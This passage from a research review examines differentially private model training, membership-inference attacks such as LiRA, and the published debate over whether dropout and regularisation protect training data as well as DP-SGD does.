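Their figures slightly overstate how well DP performs, because the budgets leave out the privacy loss from tuning on the same data. The network is also much larger than the review's and exceeds 95% accuracy without DP, so DP at ε = 8 still lowers its accuracy by about 14 points. At ε = 1, the highest budget that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues accept, its accuracy is 56.4%.

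### Accuracy and speed since 2022

Progress in training from scratch has been slow since then. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) compare published results in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, where the best accuracy for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without other data is 82.5%. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) still uses DeepMind's recipe as its state-of-the-art DP-SGD baseline. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 64% to 73% for a method that adds noise to fewer parameters, compared with 55% to 68% for plain DP-SGD.

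Accuracy has improved more at strict privacy budgets. Bao and Bindschaedler list a model that reaches 72.3% at ε = 1, about 15 points above DeepMind's from-scratch result at the same budget. Its developers first trained it on images generated by random processes, a step that requires no personal data.

Bao and Bindschaedler also tested 11 recent techniques. They reproduced the reported results of all 11 in the original settings, but only seven fully kept their advantage on other data sets or network designs. The techniques that fell short often came from papers that used few test tasks or a single training run. DP adds further randomness to training, so one lucky run can make a technique look much better than it is. The same caution applies to the review's experiment, which gives one figure per setting and no error bars.

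The highest recent numbers, 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.6% at ε = 8, need even more careful interpretation. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report them in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* for a method that protects the images but treats the labels as public, which they acknowledge is weaker protection than DP-SGD's.

The proof also seems to have a gap. They add noise to the network's output probabilities and treat everything afterwards as harmless processing of noisy data. But computing the gradients also requires the signals that the original image produced inside the network, and these carry no noise. Unless someone closes the gap, the stated ε doesn't hold, and the results aren't evidence that private training has become this accurate.

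Public data make a much larger difference. De and colleagues pre-trained a network on ImageNet without privacy, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with DP, and reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1. For this task, the review's claim that a safe budget makes accuracy unacceptable was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. The review's own transfer-learning model had already reached 79.1% at ε = 1, six percentage points below the unprotected version.

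ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist of everyday photographs, however, unlike most hospitals' private data. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) tried the same methods on chest X-rays and on retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease. They measured performance by AUC, where 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect. A network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 69.3% on the retinal images at ε = 1, 80.8% at ε = 8 and 83.6% without differential privacy. The best published model without privacy scores 95.1%.

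DeepMind's refinements didn't transfer well either. In a network without pre-training, at ε = 3, better normalisation raised the retinal score from 57.1% to 66.4%, but the other four changes together added only 0.3 points.

The objection about accuracy still holds for models trained from scratch at ε = 1 or below, where the best CIFAR-10 result with a sound guarantee is more than 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. It mostly doesn't hold when suitable public data exist. For medical images, the loss of accuracy at ε = 8 can be small, but Blanco-Justicia and colleagues wouldn't accept a privacy budget that large.

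The objection about running time has held up better. Bao and Bindschaedler, citing earlier papers, report that DP-SGD is 10 to 30 times slower per epoch than ordinary training. DeepMind's recipe increases the running time further because it computes gradients for 16 or 32 copies of every image.

### Memorisation without overfitting

The review's recommendation depends on overfitting being the main source of leakage. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) had already reported evidence against this in *The Secret Sharer*. They planted a canary, a sentence containing a random nine-digit number, in the training text of a small language model, then ranked all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigned to each.

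Their measure, exposure, is log₂ of the number of candidates minus log₂ of the canary's rank. A typical number that was never in the text has an exposure of about 1. At the maximum of about 30, the canary ranks first and an attacker can extract it.

The canary reached maximum exposure without any overfitting. In a version of the test with less text, exposure peaked at the tenth epoch, when the model's error on new text was lowest and before overfitting began. Weight decay reduced the overfitting but left exposure unchanged. Dropout had no statistically significant effect on exposure at any rate from 0 to 90%, with ten models trained at each rate.

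DP-SGD did reduce exposure, from 31 to 1.8 at ε = 5.26, while the error on new text rose by about a fifth. Even at ε = 10⁹, exposure was only 2.8. This supports another of the review's claims, that protection in practice comes from the noise rather than from the value of ε, although the clipping also contributes. But these results are hard to reconcile with the advice to use dropout instead of DP-SGD.

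*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) offers three explanations for the conflict. First, Carlini and colleagues didn't look for the best settings of the anti-overfitting methods, whereas the review did. Second, Carlini and colleagues measured usefulness by validation loss, while the review used accuracy. Third, random canaries are outliers, which are easy to detect and so make privacy look worse than it is.

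The point about tuning is weak because Carlini and colleagues tested a wider range of dropout rates than the review did, although they didn't combine dropout with L2. Insufficient tuning is a better criticism of the review, which chose among six anti-overfitting settings for each task but tested DP with only one clipping norm and a borrowed learning rate. Loss and accuracy do differ, but that doesn't matter here because exposure, which failed to improve, is a measure of privacy.

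The point about outliers is accurate, and Carlini and colleagues would agree, since they recommend unusual canaries for estimating the worst case. But they also extracted real secrets, including two credit card numbers and a social security number, from separate models trained on the emails of Enron employees who had sent sensitive numbers. They stopped training each model at its lowest validation loss. Domingo-Ferrer himself writes, later in the same paper, that outliers are more privacy-sensitive than common records and more interesting to attackers.

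The two experiments are compatible, because they measure different risks in different kinds of model. An image classifier that produces ten probabilities can't output a credit card number. Memorisation also depends on scale. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that Google's Smart Compose, an email-writing model trained on billions of word sequences, had memorised canaries that occurred very rarely. The review's results give some reason to think that dropout and L2 protect typical records in a classifier, but no reason to think they protect unusual ones, since an average over thousands of ordinary records would barely change if the model had memorised one unusual record.

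## How far membership attacks measure privacy

When a privacy budget is too large to guarantee anything, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues recommend attacking the trained model and reporting how much it leaks. They acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound on the leakage. Since then, researchers at ETH Zurich have argued that the usual scores understate the risk to the most exposed people, while Domingo-Ferrer's group now argues that the attacks make the risk to almost everyone look greater than it is.

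### The likelihood-ratio attack

Both sides rely on the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and five co-authors published in 2022. Simpler attacks apply one threshold to every record, so they wrongly flag easy records that any good model would classify confidently. LiRA judges each record by its own standard:

1. Draw many random training sets from data like the target's, with the record in about half of them, and train a shadow model on each.
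2. Note each shadow model's confidence p in the record's label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which gives roughly bell-shaped scores.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from models that didn't.
4. Compute the target model's score, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.
5. Answer "member" if the ratio is above a threshold that keeps false positives rare.

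Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a person "truck". Shadow models trained on the photograph might give that label a probability of 90%, and those trained without it 1%, so their log-odds scores centre on about 2.2 and −4.6. A target model that gives 80%, a score of 1.4, was almost certainly trained on the photograph. For a clear picture of a truck, both groups might give 99%, so the attacker learns nothing.

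### The records that averages hide

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate the problem with averages using a useless defence they invented called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy, while everyone else has complete privacy. Averaged over 50,000 records, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.00002, and adding more people makes the defence look safer still.

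Real data show a milder version of the same pattern. Aerni and colleagues measured the risk to each image in CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000, using 20,000 models that were each trained on a random half of the set. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 4% of members overall, but it detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. These images were already in the data set, so Domingo-Ferrer's objection to the random canaries in *The Secret Sharer* doesn't apply to them.

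Since few researchers can train 20,000 models, Aerni and colleagues recommend planting 500 canaries that resemble the most exposed records and training 64 models. They re-tested five published or commonly discussed defences this way, one of them in two versions. The table shows the share of members detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the canary column, they also adapted the attacks to each defence, so the type of record doesn't explain the whole gap between the last two columns.

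| Method | Idea | Test accuracy | Typical images detected | Canaries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | Lower the model's confidence and scramble the confidences it reports | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Keep the training error above a set level | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Train the final model on predictions from models that never saw the record in question | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
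| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learn features without labels | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Learn features without labels | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | Train the final model only on synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | Clip gradients and add noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 100 million | The same with less protection | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
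| DP-SGD, tuned for still higher accuracy | The same with less protection again | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Of the five defences, data-free distillation exposes the second-most canaries, after RelaxLoss, even though it looks the safest on typical images. SELENA comes with a proof that its predictions for a record reveal nothing about that record's membership, but the proof doesn't account for near-duplicates. A mislabelled image changes what the first-stage models predict for a similar image, and the final model then learns the mistake.

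DP-SGD leaked far less than the five defences at similar accuracy, even with privacy budgets too large to give a meaningful guarantee. HAMP, the best of the five, exposed ten times as many canaries as the DP-SGD model with about the same accuracy. DP-SGD lost this advantage near 92% accuracy, where SELENA was more accurate and leaked less.

These results support Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' point that noise can still protect people when ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Researchers therefore have to measure how much protection the noise provides. But the results also weaken the review's comparison, which relied on average scores and a weak DP baseline. A properly tuned baseline might have reversed the review's conclusion.

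Aerni and colleagues didn't test the plain dropout and L2 regularization that the review recommends. Their undefended model did use weight decay and shifted and flipped copies of the images, two mild measures against overfitting, and LiRA still detected every canary. With RelaxLoss, a defense that targets overfitting directly, LiRA detected 74% of them. This casts doubt on the review's recommendation, though stronger dropout could do better.

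### LiRA against well-regularised models

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (March 2026), Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer argue that earlier tests attacked models with unusually bad overfitting. They first reproduced the original LiRA set-up. To reduce overfitting, they then trained models with 10% dropout, stronger weight decay and more heavily altered images, and finally added transfer learning from ImageNet with a different network.

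| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | LiRA | LiRA, shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Anti-overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Anti-overfitting and transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The last two columns give detection rates at a 0.1% false positive rate. The shared-variance version assumes the same spread for every record's bell curves and works better against the less overfitted models. An attacker would choose it, so the real fall in detection is from 10.3% to 3.5% and then 0.8%. The anti-overfitting methods didn't reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they lowered it by one to two points on CIFAR-100 and on a set of shopping records.

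Altering the images seems to have mattered more than dropout. In a side experiment with another network, 50% dropout cut detection from 5.9% to 1.0% but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 90.0%. Altering the images more heavily, with no dropout, cut detection to 1.9% and left accuracy at 93.7%. The 2022 review didn't test this method.

Jebreel and Sánchez also question how far an attacker could trust a positive result. An outsider can't tune the attack's threshold on the target's training data and must use one from the shadow models, which may not fit the target. When the group aimed for 0.001% false positives against the model trained to limit overfitting, standard LiRA produced 0.033% on average. Its positive results were correct 91% of the time if 10% of the candidates were members of the training data, and 67% of the time if 1% were. With transfer learning, these figures fell to 71% and 49%.

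The shared-variance version of the attack is harder to dismiss. When a tenth of the candidates were members, 97% of the images it flagged as members of the anti-overfitting model's training set were correctly identified. It found only 0.64% of members, but that is roughly 160 images in a training set of about 25,000.

The attack also flags different records from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the procedure twelve times with different random seeds. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one repetition, only 367 were flagged in all twelve. The ranking of images by risk was much more stable, so they recommend using LiRA to rank records rather than to pick out a short list of vulnerable ones. They accept that this instability does not help someone whose record a particular released model exposes.

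All these detection rates are population averages. RelaxLoss had a rate of 2.2% on typical images and 74% on canaries, so a rate of 2.7% is a poor guide to how exposed the most vulnerable records are. For 401 images, the attack correctly identified at least half of the 128 models trained on the image in at least one repetition, with no false positives among the 128 others. No image met this standard in all twelve repetitions, but some records evidently remain badly exposed after training meant to reduce overfitting.

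The effect of transfer learning also depends on how much data there is. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) studied fine-tuned image classifiers without DP. In its simplified mathematical model, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as many examples halve the difference. Experiments on real images followed a similar pattern. The decline was slower for the most exposed record, and Tobaben and colleagues estimate that protecting such records adequately would take an extremely large data set.

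Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that DP "may become unnecessary" when models generalise well. They didn't train a DP model for comparison, so their experiments can't show whether DP would have protected the images that remained exposed.

### Smaller budgets in the NIST genomics challenge

A 2025 contest run by NIST provides evidence on whether a smaller ε reduces measured leakage. De Carvalho Bertoli, a contestant, describes it in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026). Four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants per plant. Contestants had to say which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. They knew which records one client had trained on, because the scenario assumed that this client was working with the attacker.

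de Carvalho Bertoli combined seven simple attacks with the model's error on each record. A separate test used the cooperating client's 13 members and 103 non-members, and allowed at most one false positive. It compared the combined attack with a simplified LiRA that used no shadow models.

| Training | Correct answers out of 73 | Members found out of 13, combined attack | Members found out of 13, simplified LiRA |
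|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 39 | 6 | 12 |
| ε = 200 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| ε = 10 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing would give about 19 correct answers out of 73. Leakage fell as the privacy budget ε shrank, whereas the 2022 review's scores barely changed with ε. With so few records, either step alone could be due to chance, but the total fall from 39 to 18 is too large to be. The first step also changed the optimiser and normalisation, so differential privacy may not account for the whole fall.

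The review cautions that a membership attack gives only a lower bound on leakage. At ε = 200, for example, an auditor using only the simplified LiRA would have reported no leakage, but the combined attack found four of the 13 members.

The contest also supports the review's complaint about accuracy. In a separate simulation of the same task, models reached about 93% accuracy without DP and 80% to 85% at ε = 200. At ε = 10 they reached only 16% to 47%, when random guessing would give 25%. If the contest's own ε = 10 models had learned equally little, they would have had little information about their training data to leak.

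### When membership does harm

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (March 2026) surveyed 13 membership attacks in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*. They set five conditions, all of which an attack must meet at once to be a real threat, and checked 61 combinations of attack and data set against these conditions wherever the original papers gave enough information.

| Condition | Requirement | Result |
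|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | The data cover a whole population, matching records share the same secret, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No data set covers a whole population |
| Little overfitting | Training accuracy is at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of 37 pass |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy is within 5% of the best known | 12 of 50 pass |
| Reliability | At least 95% of positive answers are right when a tenth of candidates are members | 16 of 61 pass |
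| Affordable cost | The attack needs no more than one extra model and modest computation | 5 of 13 attacks pass |

No attack met even the last four conditions at once. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because two of those conditions concern the models that researchers chose to attack, and testing an attack on a poor model doesn't show how well it would work on a good one. The accuracy requirement is also strict. The best known accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, which puts the cut-off at about 94.5%, so the group's own anti-overfitting model, at 94.1%, would fail.

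Whether an attack requires too much computation also depends on the model. Jebreel and colleagues consider LiRA too computationally demanding for most realistic settings, but the group's other study trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 in about 29 hours on one consumer graphics card. Training that many shadow models would be impractical for a very large model.

Their point about reliability is sound, and it follows from a short formula. If p is the share of candidates who are members, the share of positive answers that are right is

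precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

One early attack on CIFAR-100 had a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 3.06%. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are members, it flags 495 members and about 15 non-members, a precision of 97%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are members, it flags 99 members and about 28 non-members, and precision falls to 78%.

But an attack with a low false positive rate can still be precise after this correction. On Texas-100, a set of patient records, LiRA found 33.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If a tenth of the candidates are members, the formula gives a precision of 97%, and Jebreel and colleagues rate the attack as reliable. They couldn't check the target model for overfitting because the original paper didn't report the model's accuracy.

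The sensitive-disclosure condition depends on deniability. In a 2025 example from Domingo-Ferrer, an attacker, Alice, knows a few facts about her neighbour Neil, such as his age and job, and finds that a matching record was in the training data. If the data cover only part of the population, the record could belong to someone else who fits the description, so Neil can deny being a member. If the data cover everyone, his membership was already known. Jebreel and colleagues call this the membership paradox.

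The argument works for Alice, who knows only a few facts, but it fails for an attacker who holds the full record. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the genomes of patients who all have the same disorder, and a DNA-testing company has Neil's genome on file. The clinic's data cover a tiny part of the population, so his membership isn't public knowledge. His genome matches nobody else's, so he can't claim that the record belongs to someone else. He can still say that the attack made a mistake, but that defence depends on the attack's precision, not on whether the data are exhaustive.

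Both papers concede that knowing someone is in a dataset reveals their diagnosis when every member shares it. The remaining argument is that the attacker's assumed knowledge must be plausible, which depends on the case. A neighbour rarely has someone's genome, but a testing company, a hospital or an insurer may have very detailed records.

Jebreel and colleagues are also inconsistent about how certain the attacker must be. They say at one point that an attack should significantly shift the attacker's beliefs, and elsewhere that the inference must be unequivocal. In the 78% example, the probability of membership rises from 10% to 78%, which easily meets the weaker standard and would be enough for an insurer deciding whom to investigate.

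### The change in the group's position

In 2022, Domingo-Ferrer and his co-authors argued that private machine learning needed to be tested with attacks and usually wasn't. By 2025, Domingo-Ferrer argued that attacks make the risk look greater than it is and that defences such as DP "may be often unnecessary". He also argued that EU rules wrongly treat releasing a trained model as about as risky as releasing its training data, and that this burdens an EU industry already behind those of the US and China. The 2026 review of attacks suggests relaxing regulation unless someone develops better attacks.

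These positions can be partly reconciled. Statistical disclosure control matches protection to measured risk, so if good attacks on good models reveal little, light protection is reasonable. The 2026 review similarly advises checking whether the training data could reveal anything sensitive. If they could, it recommends using sampling or replacing the risky values with synthetic ones, and avoiding overfitting.

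Membership attacks give only a lower bound on privacy leakage. Doubts about them also weaken an earlier experiment by Domingo-Ferrer's group, because its claim that dropout and L2 regularization protect as well as differential privacy (DP) rests entirely on attack scores. The 2026 review nevertheless cites that experiment as evidence that anti-overfitting methods offer a better trade-off than DP.

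The group's claims also differ in scope. Domingo-Ferrer's 2025 conclusion covers machine learning in general, although he notes that fine-tuned language models are far more vulnerable to membership attacks than pre-trained ones. The 2026 review covers only predictive models and acknowledges that generative models memorise and leak training data. Jebreel and Sánchez are the most cautious, writing that the strongest protection where data are scarce or unbalanced is to combine attacks like LiRA with formal privacy guarantees.
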